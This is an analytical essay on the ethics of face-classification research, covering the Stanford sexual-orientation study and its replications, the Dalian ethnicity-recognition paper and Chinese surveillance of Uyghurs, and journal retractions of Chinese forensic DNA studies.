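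## The Stanford study of sexual orientation and dating photographs

A rule against using a different source for each group's photographs would not have stopped the best-known paper of this kind, *Deep neural networks are more accurate than humans at detecting sexual orientation* (2018). Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski of Stanford University got the paper's photographs of gay and straight people from the same American dating website. Unlike Hashemi and Hall, they also had approval from an ethics committee. A leading psychology journal accepted the paper, checked its ethics again after gay rights groups protested, and then published it. Two later studies found that software could make the same distinction in new photographs, but researchers still disagree about what the software detects.

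### How the classifier worked

Wang and Kosinski used 35,326 photographs of 14,776 white users of the site, about half of them men and about half gay. They inferred each user's orientation from the sex of the partners the user was seeking. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, checked the users' sex and ethnicity against sample pictures. *The study has been approved by the IRB* (PERVADE team, 2017) reports that the sample picture of a white man showed Kosinski himself.

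The two researchers did not train a neural network to detect sexual orientation. They started from VGG-Face, an existing network for recognising individuals, which had learned from a million photographs of 2,622 celebrities. Leuner (2018), in *A Replication Study*, describes the procedure. The last layer of VGG-Face names the person in the picture. Without that layer, the network turns each face into 4,096 numbers, which nobody can readily interpret but which tend to be similar for two pictures of the same person. Wang and Kosinski compressed these to 500 numbers and fitted a logistic regression, a standard statistical model that gives each number a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

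p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + b₅₀₀x₅₀₀))

Here x₁ to x₅₀₀ describe the face, and the b's are the weights. Wang and Kosinski fitted separate models for men and women. They divided the photographs into 20 parts and scored each part with a model fitted to the other 19. They also asked human judges to guess sexual orientation from the same pictures.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier, one photograph per person | 0.81 | 0.71 |
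| Classifier, five photographs per person | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Human judges | 0.61 | 0.54 |

These figures are AUCs, so 0.81 means that the classifier scores a randomly chosen gay man above a randomly chosen straight man 81% of the time. Newspapers generally reported them as percentages, which made them sound like the share of people the classifier labelled correctly. Anyone using such software on strangers would face a harder task, because they would not be choosing between two people known to include exactly one gay person.

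### How many of the people it picks out are gay?

*Author Note*, an online commentary that Kosinski and Wang last updated in 2022, works through an example with a more realistic population. In the example, 70 of 1,000 men are gay, and the classifier has five photographs of each man and an AUC of 0.91. It gives each man a probability of being gay, and the user decides how many of the top-ranked men to label as gay.

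| Men labelled gay | Actually gay | Actually straight | Gay men missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10 | 9 | 1 | 61 |
| Top 30 | 23 | 7 | 47 |
| Top 100 | 47 | 53 | 23 |

A random choice of 100 men would include about seven gay men, so the classifier does nearly seven times better than chance but is still wrong about more than half of the men it labels as gay. A persecuting government might accept that error rate and harm straight men as well as gay men. The example also assumes that the classifier works as well on the general public as on users of one dating site.

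Some critics objected that calling everyone straight would be right 93% of the time, which beats the study's reported 91%. Kosinski and Wang accept the arithmetic but reply that accuracy is a poor measure for rare traits. They concede too much, because the study's figure is an AUC of 0.91, which cannot be compared with 93% accuracy. In their own example, labelling as gay the 30 men the classifier ranks most likely to be gay correctly classifies 23 gay men and 923 straight men out of 1,000, an accuracy of 94.6%.

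### Protest and a second ethics check

According to the preprint's title page, Stanford's institutional review board (IRB) had approved the study. The *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, which the American Psychological Association (APA) owns, had already accepted the paper when The Economist reported on it in September 2017. Big Think reported that the journal's acceptance message called the work "very innovative".

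On 8 September the media advocacy group GLAAD and the Human Rights Campaign (HRC), a civil rights organisation, issued a joint press release, quoted at length in *GLAAD and HRC Denounce Study* (Towle, 2017). HRC's Ashland Johnson called the research "junk science" and asked readers to imagine "a brutal regime" using it to persecute people it believed to be gay. GLAAD's Jim Halloran said that the software had only found a pattern among some openly gay white people on dating sites, and called the result "a description of beauty standards". The release also wrongly said that the study had not been peer reviewed. In the LGBTQ press, Alex Bollinger of LGBTQ Nation called the two groups' statement silly and suggested waiting for more studies.

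GLAAD and HRC had known about the work for months. In a footnote, the paper's authors say they shared the results in advance with several LGBTQ organisations. But the two groups said they had raised their concerns on a call with Stanford and the researchers, and that there was no follow-up. Dan Simpson, a gay statistician, pointed out the tension between the two accounts in his sardonic critique *Amateurs, dilettantes, hacks, cowboys, clones* (2017).

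The journal then put publication on hold and told Kosinski that there were concerns about the project's "ethical status", particularly its use of facial images. Shinobu Kitayama, one of the journal's editors, told The Outline that the review might take "some weeks" (*That study on artificially intelligent "gaydar" is now under ethical review*), but the APA finished within days and let the paper go ahead.

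Inside Higher Ed reported that the check concerned the copyright of publicly available photographs and how Stanford's IRB had assessed the project. KQED's *Study Claiming AI Can Detect Sexual Orientation Cleared for Publication* described it as a review of documents the researchers had submitted, intended to substantiate the IRB's vetting.

Neither account mentions anyone re-examining the classifier or the harm it might do to people outside the dataset. The IRB probably did not consider that harm either, because such long-range effects are outside its remit. The PERVADE team, who study the ethics of research on large datasets, thought that Stanford's approval probably meant only that the study posed no new risk to the people in the photographs. They could not be certain, because IRB applications are rarely public. Kosinski nevertheless told Inside Higher Ed that the APA had "reconfirmed that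 the study was conducted with due ethical cautions".

Critics of the study's conduct were mainly worried about the people in the pictures, who had not agreed to take part, rather than about copyright, which protects a picture's owner. *Is this research ethical?*, a post on a computer security blog, argued that the site's users might be entitled to object even if nobody could identify them. It compared them to a Catholic woman who, under European privacy law, may refuse to let researchers on contraception use her anonymised medical record.

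Some people saw the extra check as a threat to academic freedom because it followed a public backlash. Stanford's business school defended publication and posted Kosinski (2017), *A Word from the Coauthor about a Recent Peer-Reviewed Study*, on its website with a dean's statement that research findings are properly a matter for academic debate.

The outcome depended on whether the authors had an ethics committee's approval, not on whether the classifier could correctly infer traits from faces. The same was later true for Hashemi and Hall.

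### Fixed features or self-presentation?

Taking all the photographs from one website removes some confounds, but people choose which pictures to post there, and gay and straight people may choose differently. Wang and Kosinski accepted that grooming played some part. They argued that the shape of the face mattered too, and gave several reasons:

- VGG-Face learned to recognise the same person in different pictures, so it should mostly ignore passing details such as lighting and expression.
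- They cropped the pictures to the face, and their heat maps showed the classifier relying on facial areas rather than the background.
- A model that used only the outline of the face still achieved an AUC of 0.75 for men and 0.63 for women.
- The classifier did about as well on a separate set of Facebook photographs.

The Facebook test is weaker than it sounds. Wang and Kosinski identified gay men by looking for users who were interested in men and liked at least two Facebook pages from a list popular with gay men, such as "I love being Gay" and "Manhunt". Simpson objected that men who advertise their orientation this way are an unusual sample. They may well advertise it in their profile pictures too.

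Wang and Kosinski also wrote that their results gave "strong support" to the prenatal hormone theory. According to this theory, male fetuses exposed to too little androgen (a group of hormones that includes testosterone), and female fetuses exposed to too much, are more likely to be gay as adults. These hormones also affect how the face grows, so the theory predicts that gay men will have slightly feminine faces on average and lesbians slightly masculine ones. The average faces in the study fitted this prediction, and the average gay man's face had a narrower jaw, longer nose and larger forehead than the average straight man's.

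The PERVADE team complained that the study discussed hormones at length but included no biological measurements. The reasoning is also circular, because the paper uses the faces as evidence for the theory, and *Author Note* cites the theory as "perhaps most importantly" a reason to believe that the classifier was detecting real facial differences. The photographs can support a theory about biology only if the differences in them are biological, which is disputed.

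In *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell looked for more ordinary explanations of the Stanford results. They had already criticised Wu and Zhang's work in "Physiognomy's New Clothes". This time they asked 8,000 Americans 77 yes-or-no questions about their appearance, habits and sexuality. Lesbians used eyeshadow much less than straight women. Gay men and lesbians wore glasses more than straight people, and more of them liked how they looked in glasses. Among men under 31, those attracted only to women were 75% more likely to have a beard, goatee or moustache, but the difference vanished among men in their forties, a pattern that fashion explains better than hormones in the womb do.

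Wang and Kosinski had noticed that straight men's average face was darker than gay men's, and mentioned research linking testosterone to darker skin. The survey suggested a simpler cause, sun exposure, since straight men were 29% more likely to work outdoors.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues then tried to match the classifier without using photographs. Given one lesbian and one straight woman, they guessed that the one who wore eyeshadow was straight, and tossed a coin if both or neither did. They were right 63% of the time. With six more questions, about things such as hair length and lipstick, they were right 70% of the time, almost the same as the classifier's 71% from one photograph. But this comparison covers only women, and the classifier did considerably better on men.

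Unlike make-up, the camera angle might explain a longer nose or a narrower jaw. A photograph taken from below makes the chin look larger and the nose shorter, and the three critics suggested that straight men tend to take their selfies from that angle. VGG-Face's output is not completely unaffected by such things. Tom White, a researcher in New Zealand, found that a classifier using this output could tell happy faces from neutral ones 92% of the time, and could pick out faces turned to the right with no errors in 576 images.

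Some evidence also comes from human judges. In an early study of social media photographs, people identified gay men about 58% of the time from one set of pictures, but only 52% of the time from Facebook pictures that the men's friends had posted. Together, this evidence makes self-presentation a plausible explanation for much of Wang and Kosinski's result. It does not prove that their classifier used eyeshadow or camera angles, because a survey cannot show which features a classifier uses.

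### Two replications

John Leuner repeated the study for a master's degree at the University of Pretoria, using 20,910 dating photographs of 10,372 people from many countries. His method based on VGG-Face achieved an AUC of 0.68 for men and 0.77 for women, whereas the original method did better on men. A second model used only the positions of facial features and scored 0.62 for men and 0.72 for women. The outline of the face, which Wang and Kosinski had found especially informative, was among the least useful features in Leuner's data.

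Leuner also shrank each picture to a grid of five by five coloured squares, which left no visible nose, jaw or glasses. A model using these grids still achieved an AUC of 0.63 for men and 0.72 for women, about as good as the model based on facial features. Colour and brightness must therefore carry a good deal of information. Leuner suggested possible causes, including make-up, studio lighting and the way websites compress pictures.

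Some of Leuner's other tests counted against the simplest versions of the grooming explanation. Balancing the men so that beards were equally common in both groups hardly changed the result, and the same was true of glasses. Camera angle correlated only weakly with orientation. Leuner also ran the models on portraits that Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell had taken of themselves, in which they changed their glasses, make-up, facial hair and camera angle to look more stereotypically gay or straight. The models gave each person the same label both times, but this test covered only three people.

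Leuner's dataset has a confound that the original did not. The first website Leuner used had too few gay users, so Leuner added one site for gay men and another for gay women. These two sites supplied about 90% of the gay men's pictures that Leuner downloaded and 93% of the lesbians', while every straight person's picture came from the first site. The classifier could therefore have succeeded partly by recognising how each site processed its images. A more severe form of the same confound ruined Hashemi and Hall's study. Leuner's study could avoid it by comparing only people from the first site, which had both gay and straight users.

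The other replication, *Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation* (2022), appeared in the same journal as the original. In it, Dawei Wang found that gay users of a dating website were more likely to wear glasses and that gay men uploaded brighter pictures. Wang then masked the photographs until only a thin border of background was left, and software could still classify people better than chance. It could also do so from three numbers, the brightness of the red, green and blue in a picture. Prenatal hormones cannot affect the background of a photograph, so at least part of the signal in these photographs has nothing to do with the face.

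Kosinski and Wang list both studies as successful replications. That is fair for the claim that software can predict orientation from dating photographs, but the studies weaken the claim about facial structure, because both found that pictures with no recognisable face were informative about orientation. Kosinski now puts less weight on biology. When asked about comparisons with physiognomy in an interview about a later paper on political orientation, he told Simmons (2021) that facial images contain many non-biological factors, such as self-presentation and image quality.

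### Questions about the original data

The statistician Andrew Gelman, who had criticised the study before, published a more serious complaint in December 2024. *Gayface Data Replicability Problems* (Gelman, 2024) presents an anonymous psychologist's reanalysis concerning a step in which Wang and Kosinski had removed some users at random to make the gay and straight groups similar in size and age.

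The reanalysts shuffled the shared data five million times and repeated that step each time. They always got between 3,994 and 4,110 gay men, but the paper reports 3,947. For lesbians the range was 3,760 to 3,846, and the paper reports 3,441. They concluded that someone must have put the data in order by hand. Gelman was not convinced that this was the only possible explanation, but agreed that the dataset did not seem to have been put together quite as the paper stated.

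The reanalysts also shuffled a later version of the data once and reran the classifier, and every AUC was below 0.57. If that is right, the study's main result does not replicate in its own dataset.

It is too early to conclude that, because Gelman had neither examined the raw data nor run the code. The shared files also differ from the originals. To protect people's anonymity, the authors had removed some variables, added a little random noise and reordered the numbers describing each face. They warned that results might be "minimally different", but Gelman thought the discrepancies were too big to fit that description. Even so, the low AUCs could have a mundane cause. For example, if the reordering separated people's labels from their own face data, the AUC would fall close to 0.5 whatever the photographs contained. Someone with access to the original files could settle the matter fairly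 quickly. Until then, the replications are good evidence that dating photographs reveal something about orientation, but they do not confirm the figure of 0.81.

### Is publishing a danger a warning?

Wang and Kosinski agreed with their critics that using such a classifier on real people would be terrible. They defended publication by arguing that the danger already existed. Governments and companies held billions of photographs, start-ups were selling software to read character from faces, and some had applied for patents years before. "We exposed an existing risk, but played no part in creating it," Kosinski wrote on the Stanford website. He told AlterNet (2017) that a scientist who knows something that could protect people should publish it. He later said that he and Wang had withheld the results for two or three years and published only after seeing press reports about the start-ups.

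The best evidence for this argument comes from Kosinski's earlier work, which suggests that a warning can do a lot of good when somebody is able to fix the problem. In 2013 he showed that software could infer intimate traits from people's Facebook "Likes", which were then public by default. Within a few weeks, according to *Author Note*, Facebook had stopped showing Likes publicly.

Kosinski told Simmons that wearing a mask would probably not help, and Dawei Wang found that masking or blurring photographs does not reliably protect people. The study's warning can therefore help mainly if lawmakers and companies act on it. But *Author Note* says that hackers and foreign intelligence services will not follow privacy laws, and that the safety of gay people ultimately depends on tolerance. It is also unclear whether lawmakers listened. OpenGlobalRights' *"AI gaydar" and the consequences for Queer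 privacy in Africa* still describes a "glaring regulatory gap" around software that predicts sexual orientation.

Much of the warning was also probably not news to the people it was meant for. The PERVADE team wrote that queer people hardly needed data scientists to tell them that surveillance would fall on minorities. The sociologist Greggor Mattson, commenting under Gelman's post, said that queer artists and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had already been studying the problem.

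Critics could reply that the paper also showed how to build such a classifier with only a free neural network, a textbook statistical model and a website where people state whom they want to date. Leuner rebuilt two of the models for a master's dissertation about a year after the preprint attracted attention, so the method is evidently easy to follow. But that also supports Wang and Kosinski, because if a master's student could do it, a state security service could probably have done it without their help.

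Wang and Kosinski did not release the finished classifier or name the dating site, which Kosinski said was to "discourage copycats". Leuner replicated the study using other sites. The secrecy also made the paper harder to check. Simpson pointed out that different gay dating sites attract very different men, who tailor their pictures to the audience, so readers could not judge how typical the sample was. The precautions were probably a bigger obstacle for critics than they would have been for a government.

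The stronger objection is that the paper made the idea more believable. Kosinski told Simmons that he wanted the public to know the start-ups "are, actually, onto something", words that a salesman for one of them could use. The Outline reported Mattson's observation that Kosinski was an adviser to Faception, the Israeli face-reading company, and Vice also reported the connection. Simpson doubted that anyone could collect enough good training data in countries where homosexuality is illegal. That is somewhat reassuring if the police there care about accuracy, but a Stanford study in a respected journal could persuade them to trust a classifier that hardly works.

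Most of that credibility was unnecessary for the warning. Kosinski and Wang say that the threat to privacy would remain even if the differences came entirely from grooming, lifestyle or fashion. The PERVADE team thought the claims about biology made people more likely to use the work against individuals. Wang and Kosinski could have warned the same people by reporting that dating photographs reveal sexual orientation, and waited to discuss hormones and jawlines until they had photographs taken under controlled conditions.

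## Recognising Uyghur, Tibetan and Korean faces

Critics of the Stanford study asked people to imagine a brutal government using a face classifier against a minority. Critics of a 2018 paper on recognising Uyghur, Tibetan and Korean faces could point to an actual government. The Uyghurs are a mostly Muslim people from Xinjiang in north-western China, and Chinese police were buying software to pick them out on camera. The critics feared that the paper would help the police do this. The publisher's formal notices about the paper deal almost entirely with where the photographs came from and who had approved the work.

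### The T-shaped regions

In *Facial feature discovery for ethnicity recognition*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) looked for the parts of the face that best separate Uyghurs, Tibetans and Koreans. Four of the five authors worked in China, and the fifth, Wanquan Liu, worked at Curtin University in Perth, Australia. The paper appeared in *WIREs Data Mining and Knowledge Discovery*, a journal of the American publisher Wiley.

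Coda Story reported that the group took more than 7,000 photographs of 300 students at Dalian Minzu University in north-eastern China. IPVM, an American firm that researches video surveillance, reported in *PRC Minority Ethnicity Recognition Research Targeted Uyghurs, Breached Ethical Standards* that the group photographed 100 students from each ethnic group, aged 18 to 22, in ideal poses and lighting.

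A program first marked landmarks on each face, such as the corners of the eyes. The researchers then considered the lines joining every pair of landmarks. Seventy landmarks would give 2,415 lines, most of them useless or redundant, so they used a standard algorithm called mRMR to choose lengths that were informative about ethnicity without duplicating one another. From these they built three T-shaped regions of the face. They classified new faces with a "sparse sensing" approach. Methods of this type try to rebuild the new picture as a weighted mixture of labelled ones, and assign it to the group whose pictures rebuild it best.

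The most successful region, which covered the eyes, nose and mouth, gave an accuracy of 78%, compared with 33% for guessing among three equal groups. The researchers also tested the T regions on a standard dataset and found them unsuitable for recognising individuals.

Few critics disputed that the method worked. All the photographs apparently came from one university, so the study doesn't have the confound that ruined the criminality papers. It is also much less surprising that a face reveals something about ancestry than that it reveals a criminal record. The 78% is still weak evidence of how well the method would work on the street. The dataset included no members of China's Han majority, so Wang and colleagues did not test whether their method could find a Uyghur in a mostly Han crowd.

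### What the police were buying

Chinese authorities had sent around a million Uyghurs to "re-education" camps by 2019, according to Coda Story, and were tracking many others with cameras, iris scans and DNA samples. China denies mistreating Uyghurs.

In April 2019 The New York Times reported that the authorities in Sanmenxia, a city in central China, had used a system 500,000 times in a month to check whether residents were Uyghurs. Demand was also growing elsewhere, and almost two dozen police departments were involved, according to a summary in The China Project's *‘Automated racism’*. Conor Healy (2021) told the Uyghur Tribunal, an unofficial inquiry in London, that government tenders requiring Uyghur face detection were common even outside Xinjiang. One project in Gansu province called for automatic labels for age, gender and "ethnicity (Han and Uyghur)".

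IPVM's *Huawei / Megvii Uyghur Alarms* identified a dozen police departments using the technology and named Hikvision, Dahua and Uniview, China's three biggest makers of security cameras, as suppliers. Hikvision has repeatedly said that it phased out minority recognition in 2018. But in December 2022 a county in Hainan awarded a $6 million contract that included a Hikvision product with Uyghur detection as standard, according to The China Project's *Hikvision still sells Uyghur-tracking surveillance cameras, and they use NVIDIA chips* (2023). In October 2023 IPVM found the entry "are they an ethnic minority" in a live Hikvision software guide. Hikvision deleted the entry when IPVM asked for comment, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *China* (2023).

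Nobody has shown that the police or a surveillance company used the Dalian paper. Coda Story found no evidence of it in 2019, and IPVM found no sign of cameras that detect Tibetans or Koreans. The companies probably did not need the paper. If Hikvision really withdrew its feature in 2018, it had developed it without waiting for the paper, which was published that August. In 2016, researchers at a Chinese biometrics conference had also presented a neural network for telling Uyghurs from Han Chinese, which is closer to what the police wanted.

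So the misuse objection is stronger against a line of research than against this one paper, and the claim that the paper by itself gave the police a new power is weak. Xinjiang University was building a database of at least 800 Uyghur and Kazakh faces, and the IEEE, a large American engineering association, published a paper about it. Springer Nature sponsored the biometrics conference when it met in Xinjiang's capital in 2018, and three prominent American researchers gave keynote speeches. Such work trains people and improves methods, and it can make ethnic recognition look like an ordinary engineering problem. Wang and colleagues mentioned the potential of face recognition in "border control, customs check, and public security".

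### Wiley's defence

The paper attracted little notice until the end of May 2019, when Os Keyes, a doctoral student, tweeted its abstract and remarked on how many recent papers were about recognising Uyghurs. The journal's editor-in-chief, Witold Pedrycz, replied that the paper had gone through a "stringent editorial process". He accepted that people might use facial recognition maliciously, and said that the editors and Wiley did not support such uses.

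The Australian television programme Four Corners also reported on Liu's work. In Curtin University's *Four Corners report*, the vice-chancellor condemned ethnic profiling but said the university had seen no evidence that the Chinese government had used the research. Liu had told the university that he gave only informal technical advice. The vice-chancellor added that it is hard to control what others do with openly published findings. That difficulty is a reason to ask about misuse before publication.

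Yves Moreau, an engineering professor at the University of Leuven in Belgium, has led the campaign for retraction. He and three other scientists asked Wiley to retract the paper in September 2019, according to a New York Times article reposted on the blog chinhdangvu1. Wiley refused that November. It said the article was "about a specific technology, not any application of that technology", and that research on facial recognition "is enriched by expanding beyond white, Caucasian subjects".

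The second argument applies to software that recognises individuals, which tends to make more mistakes with groups that are scarce in its training data. Adding Asian faces can make such software fairer. But Wang and colleagues were sorting people into ethnic groups, and they had found their T regions unsuitable for recognising individuals.

Wiley's distinction between a technology and its application also fits badly here, because an ethnicity classifier has far fewer uses than a better camera lens, which has thousands. Wiley did suggest one use when it told Times Higher Education that the paper "bridges artificial intelligence and physical anthropology" (*Chinese facial recognition scholar 'ignored questions, went home'*, 2021). An editor could have weighed the value of that anthropology against the danger to Uyghurs, but Wiley avoided the comparison in its answer.

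### From an expression of concern to another expression of concern

In September 2020 the journal issued an expression of concern about possible misrepresentation of the dataset and a figure. The Intercept's *Mass Resignations at Scientific Journal Over Ethically Fraught China Genetics Papers* pointed out that the notice did not cover the broader ethical issues.

Curtin reported the findings of its own inquiry in a letter of August 2021. It found that Liu had breached the Australian research code because he had obtained neither the required ethics approval nor the students' informed consent, and that he should not have claimed co-authorship for purely technical help. Liu had already resigned and moved to Sun Yat-sen University in China. A deputy vice-chancellor, Chris Moran, wrote that Liu had fallen ill during the investigation and had refused to respond to some of the allegations.

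Belot (2021) reported in *Curtin University lobbies for retraction of unethical AI study* that Curtin had repeatedly asked Wiley to retract the paper and remove the university's name from it. Wiley replied that it was reviewing the matter again.

Moreau gave IPVM two documents that the paper's authors had sent to Wiley. One was an undated, unsigned consent form for the students, which described the research as non-commercial but did not mention that it was about identifying ethnic groups. The other was an approval letter from Dalian Minzu University, dated two months after the authors submitted the paper. The authors said they had taken the photographs in 2014, so the approval probably came several years too late to protect the people photographed.

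In January 2022 Wiley published a correction, *Facial feature discovery for ethnicity recognition* (2022), which gave Curtin half of what it wanted by removing the affiliation and stating that Curtin did not endorse the research. But Wiley also wrote that the authors "did receive ethics and consent approval from Dalian Minzu University", without mentioning the date of the letter or the thin consent form. Someone who read only this notice might well conclude that the problem was internal to Curtin.

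The journal revised its expression of concern in March 2024, after a third party sent it new information. According to *Correction to “Expression of Concern”* (2024), pictures from the same dataset seemed to have appeared in a conference paper from 2010 and a master's thesis from 2012. If so, the authors cannot have taken all the photographs in 2014, and they had given the journal no further information about the dates. The journal article's first figure also looked the same as one in another article, which the authors had not cited.

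The new notice didn't mention surveillance or Uyghurs' safety, and it left the paper unretracted four and a half years after Moreau's first request.

### The IEEE's answer to the same silence

The IEEE retracted another paper based on the same face database, explaining that the database had been deleted and that the authors had not said whether the people in it had consented. Times Higher Education reported that the paper had appeared in *IEEE Access*, but Belot named the *IEEE Open Journal of the Computer Society*.

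In both cases the authors had stopped answering questions. The IEEE counted their silence against them, while Wiley left the matter open. Under Wiley's approach, an expression of concern can stand indefinitely if the authors never reply, because the editor may never learn enough to decide. That gives authors with something to hide a reason not to reply. The IEEE's approach puts the burden on the authors, which seems fairer when only they could have kept the consent forms.

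### Uyghur and Tibetan DNA

Most of Moreau's campaign concerns DNA. He began with Kuwait, where he helped organise opposition to a law requiring DNA samples from every resident and visitor, and later turned to China. Many of the papers he challenges report how common certain genetic patterns are in each ethnic group. Police can use these figures to interpret a match between a suspect and a sample, or to guess where an unknown suspect's family comes from. With patterns on the Y chromosome, which men inherit from their fathers, police can build family trees that cover many more men than the police have tested.

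Moreau reviewed 529 papers on forensic genetics in China from 2011 to 2018 and found that as many as half involved the police or the justice system. Of the papers with such involvement, 22% contained genetic information on Uyghurs, who are less than 1% of China's population, and 17% on Tibetans, according to the South China Morning Post's *China’s genetic profiling research faces pushback from academic journals over ethics concerns*. The imbalance is less damning than it looks, because a geneticist needs about as many samples to describe a small group as a large one, so small groups will always seem over-studied in proportion to their numbers. The police involvement is harder to dismiss, because it directly affects whether people could refuse to give a sample.

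Publishers began to act after The New York Times covered this research in December 2019. Undark's *Science and Surveillance* (2019) reported that Springer Nature was reviewing its ethics policies. In Times Higher Education's *Publishers urged to take stronger stance on Uighur persecution* (2020), Springer Nature said conference proceedings would have to follow its editorial policies, and Elsevier said it was developing guidelines for facial recognition research.

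Journals gave narrow reasons for the retractions that followed. In 2020 the *International Journal of Legal Medicine* retracted a paper on Uyghur, Kazakh and Hui DNA. Three of its authors worked for a police bureau under American sanctions. The journal's stated reason, quoted by Retraction Watch, was that the authors had not obtained their ethics committee's approval, although they had claimed in the paper to have it. Hashemi and Hall's criminality paper was retracted for much the same reason. In December 2021 *Human Genetics* retracted a study of DNA from nearly 38,000 men across China because of doubts about consent, according to The Intercept's *Journal Retracts Paper Based on DNA of Vulnerable Chinese Minorities*. At least nine of the study's 30 authors had police affiliations.

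The largest batch came from *Molecular Genetics & Genomic Medicine*, another Wiley journal. In March 2021, Moreau wrote to its editor-in-chief, Suzanne Hart, about 18 papers. Eight of the 25 editorial board members resigned that summer after months without a proper answer. The journal retracted all 18 papers in February 2024. The Guardian called it probably the biggest mass retraction over human rights (Hawkins, 2024, *Genetics journal retracts 18 papers from China due to human rights concerns*).

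The notices themselves do not mention human rights. *Retraction* (2024), the notice for a study in Kashgar, refers to "inconsistencies between the consent documentation and the research reported" and says that the documents were not detailed enough to resolve the concerns. *Retraction* (2023), a *PLOS ONE* notice about Tibetan DNA, is similar, as is *Retraction* (2025), in which Frontiers withdrew a paper on the Qiang people over its authors' objections.

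Pesquisa FAPESP's *Signs of forced consent* reported that Moreau's campaign had led to 30 retractions by 2024, and that at least 70 other papers had been under investigation for more than two years. The publisher MDPI had examined seven papers and found no ethical flaws, although one of them had several authors who worked for an academy under China's Ministry of Justice.

### When a fear of misuse becomes a complaint about consent

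Consent is a real concern in these cases, not just a pretext for objecting to the research. Joanne Smith Finley, a scholar of China at Newcastle University, told Times Higher Education that people in Xinjiang would "agree to anything" to keep themselves and their families out of the camps. A signed consent form therefore proves little when a police officer asks for blood. The same threat makes the research dangerous and the consent worthless, so objections to how the research was done and to how it could be misused have a common cause.

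Consent is also a practical test for editors, because journals already have rules about it and an editor can ask for the forms without predicting what the Chinese police will do. Applying it can protect people from further exposure. When *Molecular Genetics & Genomic Medicine* retracted the Kashgar study, it also withdrew the data, because someone might have used them to identify the participants. A retraction alone would not have prevented that. The profiles behind the *Human Genetics* paper were still in a searchable German database when the journal retracted it.

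But consent does not protect the people on whom the police later use an ethnicity classifier. If the 300 students in Dalian had given free, informed and written consent, and a committee had approved the study in advance, Curtin would have had little to complain about, but the T regions would work just as well on a Uyghur in Hangzhou who had never heard of the study. A more careful group could also train a similar classifier on public portraits, and under the American rules it might not need anyone's consent.

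Critics who want a paper retracted therefore have to look for a procedural fault, even if their main concern is something else. In 2023 Henryk Szadziewski and Louisa Greve of the Uyghur Human Rights Project complained to *BMC Public Health* about a paper based on interviews with 1,019 Uyghurs in a town run by a paramilitary organisation under international sanctions. They argued that people living under mass surveillance could neither consent nor answer honestly. The journal retracted the paper, but its stated reason was that the authors had not obtained appropriate approval before recruiting participants, as Szadziewski and Greve (2023) explain in *Retraction of XPCC Study by Prominent Medical Journal*. Another group could conclude that the same study would be acceptable if approval were obtained earlier.

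This way of arguing is also slow, because editors have to obtain documents, translate them and question institutions that may not want to help. Wiley and Springer Nature both blamed this work for delays. It does not explain every delay, since *PLOS ONE* took only three months over its Tibetan paper.

Moreau wants journals to stop publishing research that is clearly linked to serious harm, and has said that the issue is "not only a matter of informed consent". He has also argued that any academic study of DNA profiling in a Chinese population is potentially toxic. He and David Curtis, then the editor of *Annals of Human Genetics*, wrote a letter proposing a boycott of papers from China. Wiley declined to publish it, and Curtis resigned. Curtis said that Wiley's managers had worried about problems for their office in China.

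The publishers' commercial interests are a good reason to distrust their judgement, but a boycott is a bad remedy. It would punish Chinese scientists, including those who study cancer or fluid mechanics, for their government's conduct. Ed Gerstner of Springer Nature said research should be assessed on its merits and its adherence to ethical standards, wherever it comes from. Forensic genetics also helps police solve ordinary murders. As the historian Veronika Lipphardt told The Intercept, police in democratic countries have collected DNA from marginalised people in similar ways.

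### Researchers' opinions in 2020

Face-recognition researchers themselves were uneasy about such work but did not agree on what to do. In 2020 *Nature* surveyed 480 people working in facial recognition, computer vision and AI, two-thirds of them from Europe and North America. The main results, according to Biometric Update's *Ban public real-time face biometrics, 4 in 10 researchers say*, were:

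| Opinion | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Biometric research on vulnerable populations is or may be unethical | 71% |
| Such research is acceptable with consent | about 25% |
| Nobody should research the recognition of sensitive traits such as ethnicity | about 15% |
| Research on sensitive traits should require informed consent | over 40% |
| People pictured in face datasets should give specific informed consent | 40% |
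| Facial recognition research should need approval from an ethics body | just under 50% |
| Governments should ban real-time mass surveillance by face recognition | over 40% |

The 71% includes people who thought only that the research *may* be unethical, so it isn't evidence of support for a ban. It does suggest that most respondents did not think consent settled whether the research was ethical. Over 40% wanted journals to be more diligent and to retract more, but far fewer than half were confident that ethics bodies could do their job. Only a third of respondents were from outside Europe and North America, so the survey is also poor evidence of opinion in China.

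### Rules that look beyond the consent form

Szadziewski and Greve proposed that editors check submissions against a list of "atrocity red flags". An editor would ask, for example, whether the authors' institutions are under human rights sanctions, and whether United Nations reports are consistent with the claim that participants consented freely. The check would catch a paper with police co-authors from Xinjiang even if its forms were in order, but it might well miss the Dalian paper, whose authors came from ordinary universities and photographed students far from Xinjiang.

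*Molecular Genetics & Genomic Medicine* adopted a simpler rule in 2023 and no longer considers studies involving forensic genetic analysis. Editors can apply the rule quickly and without accusing anyone, and a medical journal loses little by excluding these studies. But authors can submit to other journals. Moreau thinks the 18 papers ended up at this journal partly because specialist forensic journals had become more careful. The Qiang paper that Frontiers retracted in December 2025, which described the group's "forensic characteristics", had appeared in a journal of ecology and evolution.

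## Politics, personality and autism from faces: papers published since 2021

Research of this kind continued after the disputes over criminality, sexual orientation and ethnicity. Since 2021 researchers have published papers that predict political views and careers from photographs, and dozens that claim to detect autism. One of the newer studies avoids the main faults that critics found in the older ones, but the autism papers repeat them. In late 2025 a large publisher began to withdraw the autism papers it had published.

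### Political orientation

Three years after the sexual orientation paper, Kosinski (2021), in *Facial recognition technology can expose political orientation from naturalistic facial images*, applied a similar method to pictures of 1,085,795 people from Facebook and dating websites. Given one liberal and one conservative, the software told them apart 72% of the time. Human judges were right 55% of the time, and a 100-question personality test 66%. Some of the software's success came from age, gender and ethnicity, which show in the face and are related to political views. With those controlled for, accuracy was 69%.

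Critics again brought up physiognomy and its part in scientific racism. The Debrief's *Disturbing Study Says Facial Recognition Can Determine Political Affiliation* quotes Kosinski's reply that physiognomists' lack of evidence "does not automatically mean that they are all wrong". This is true, but anyone who thinks the physiognomists were right about something still has to prove it. The 2021 study could not provide that proof, because people had chosen their own pictures, as the users of the dating site had.

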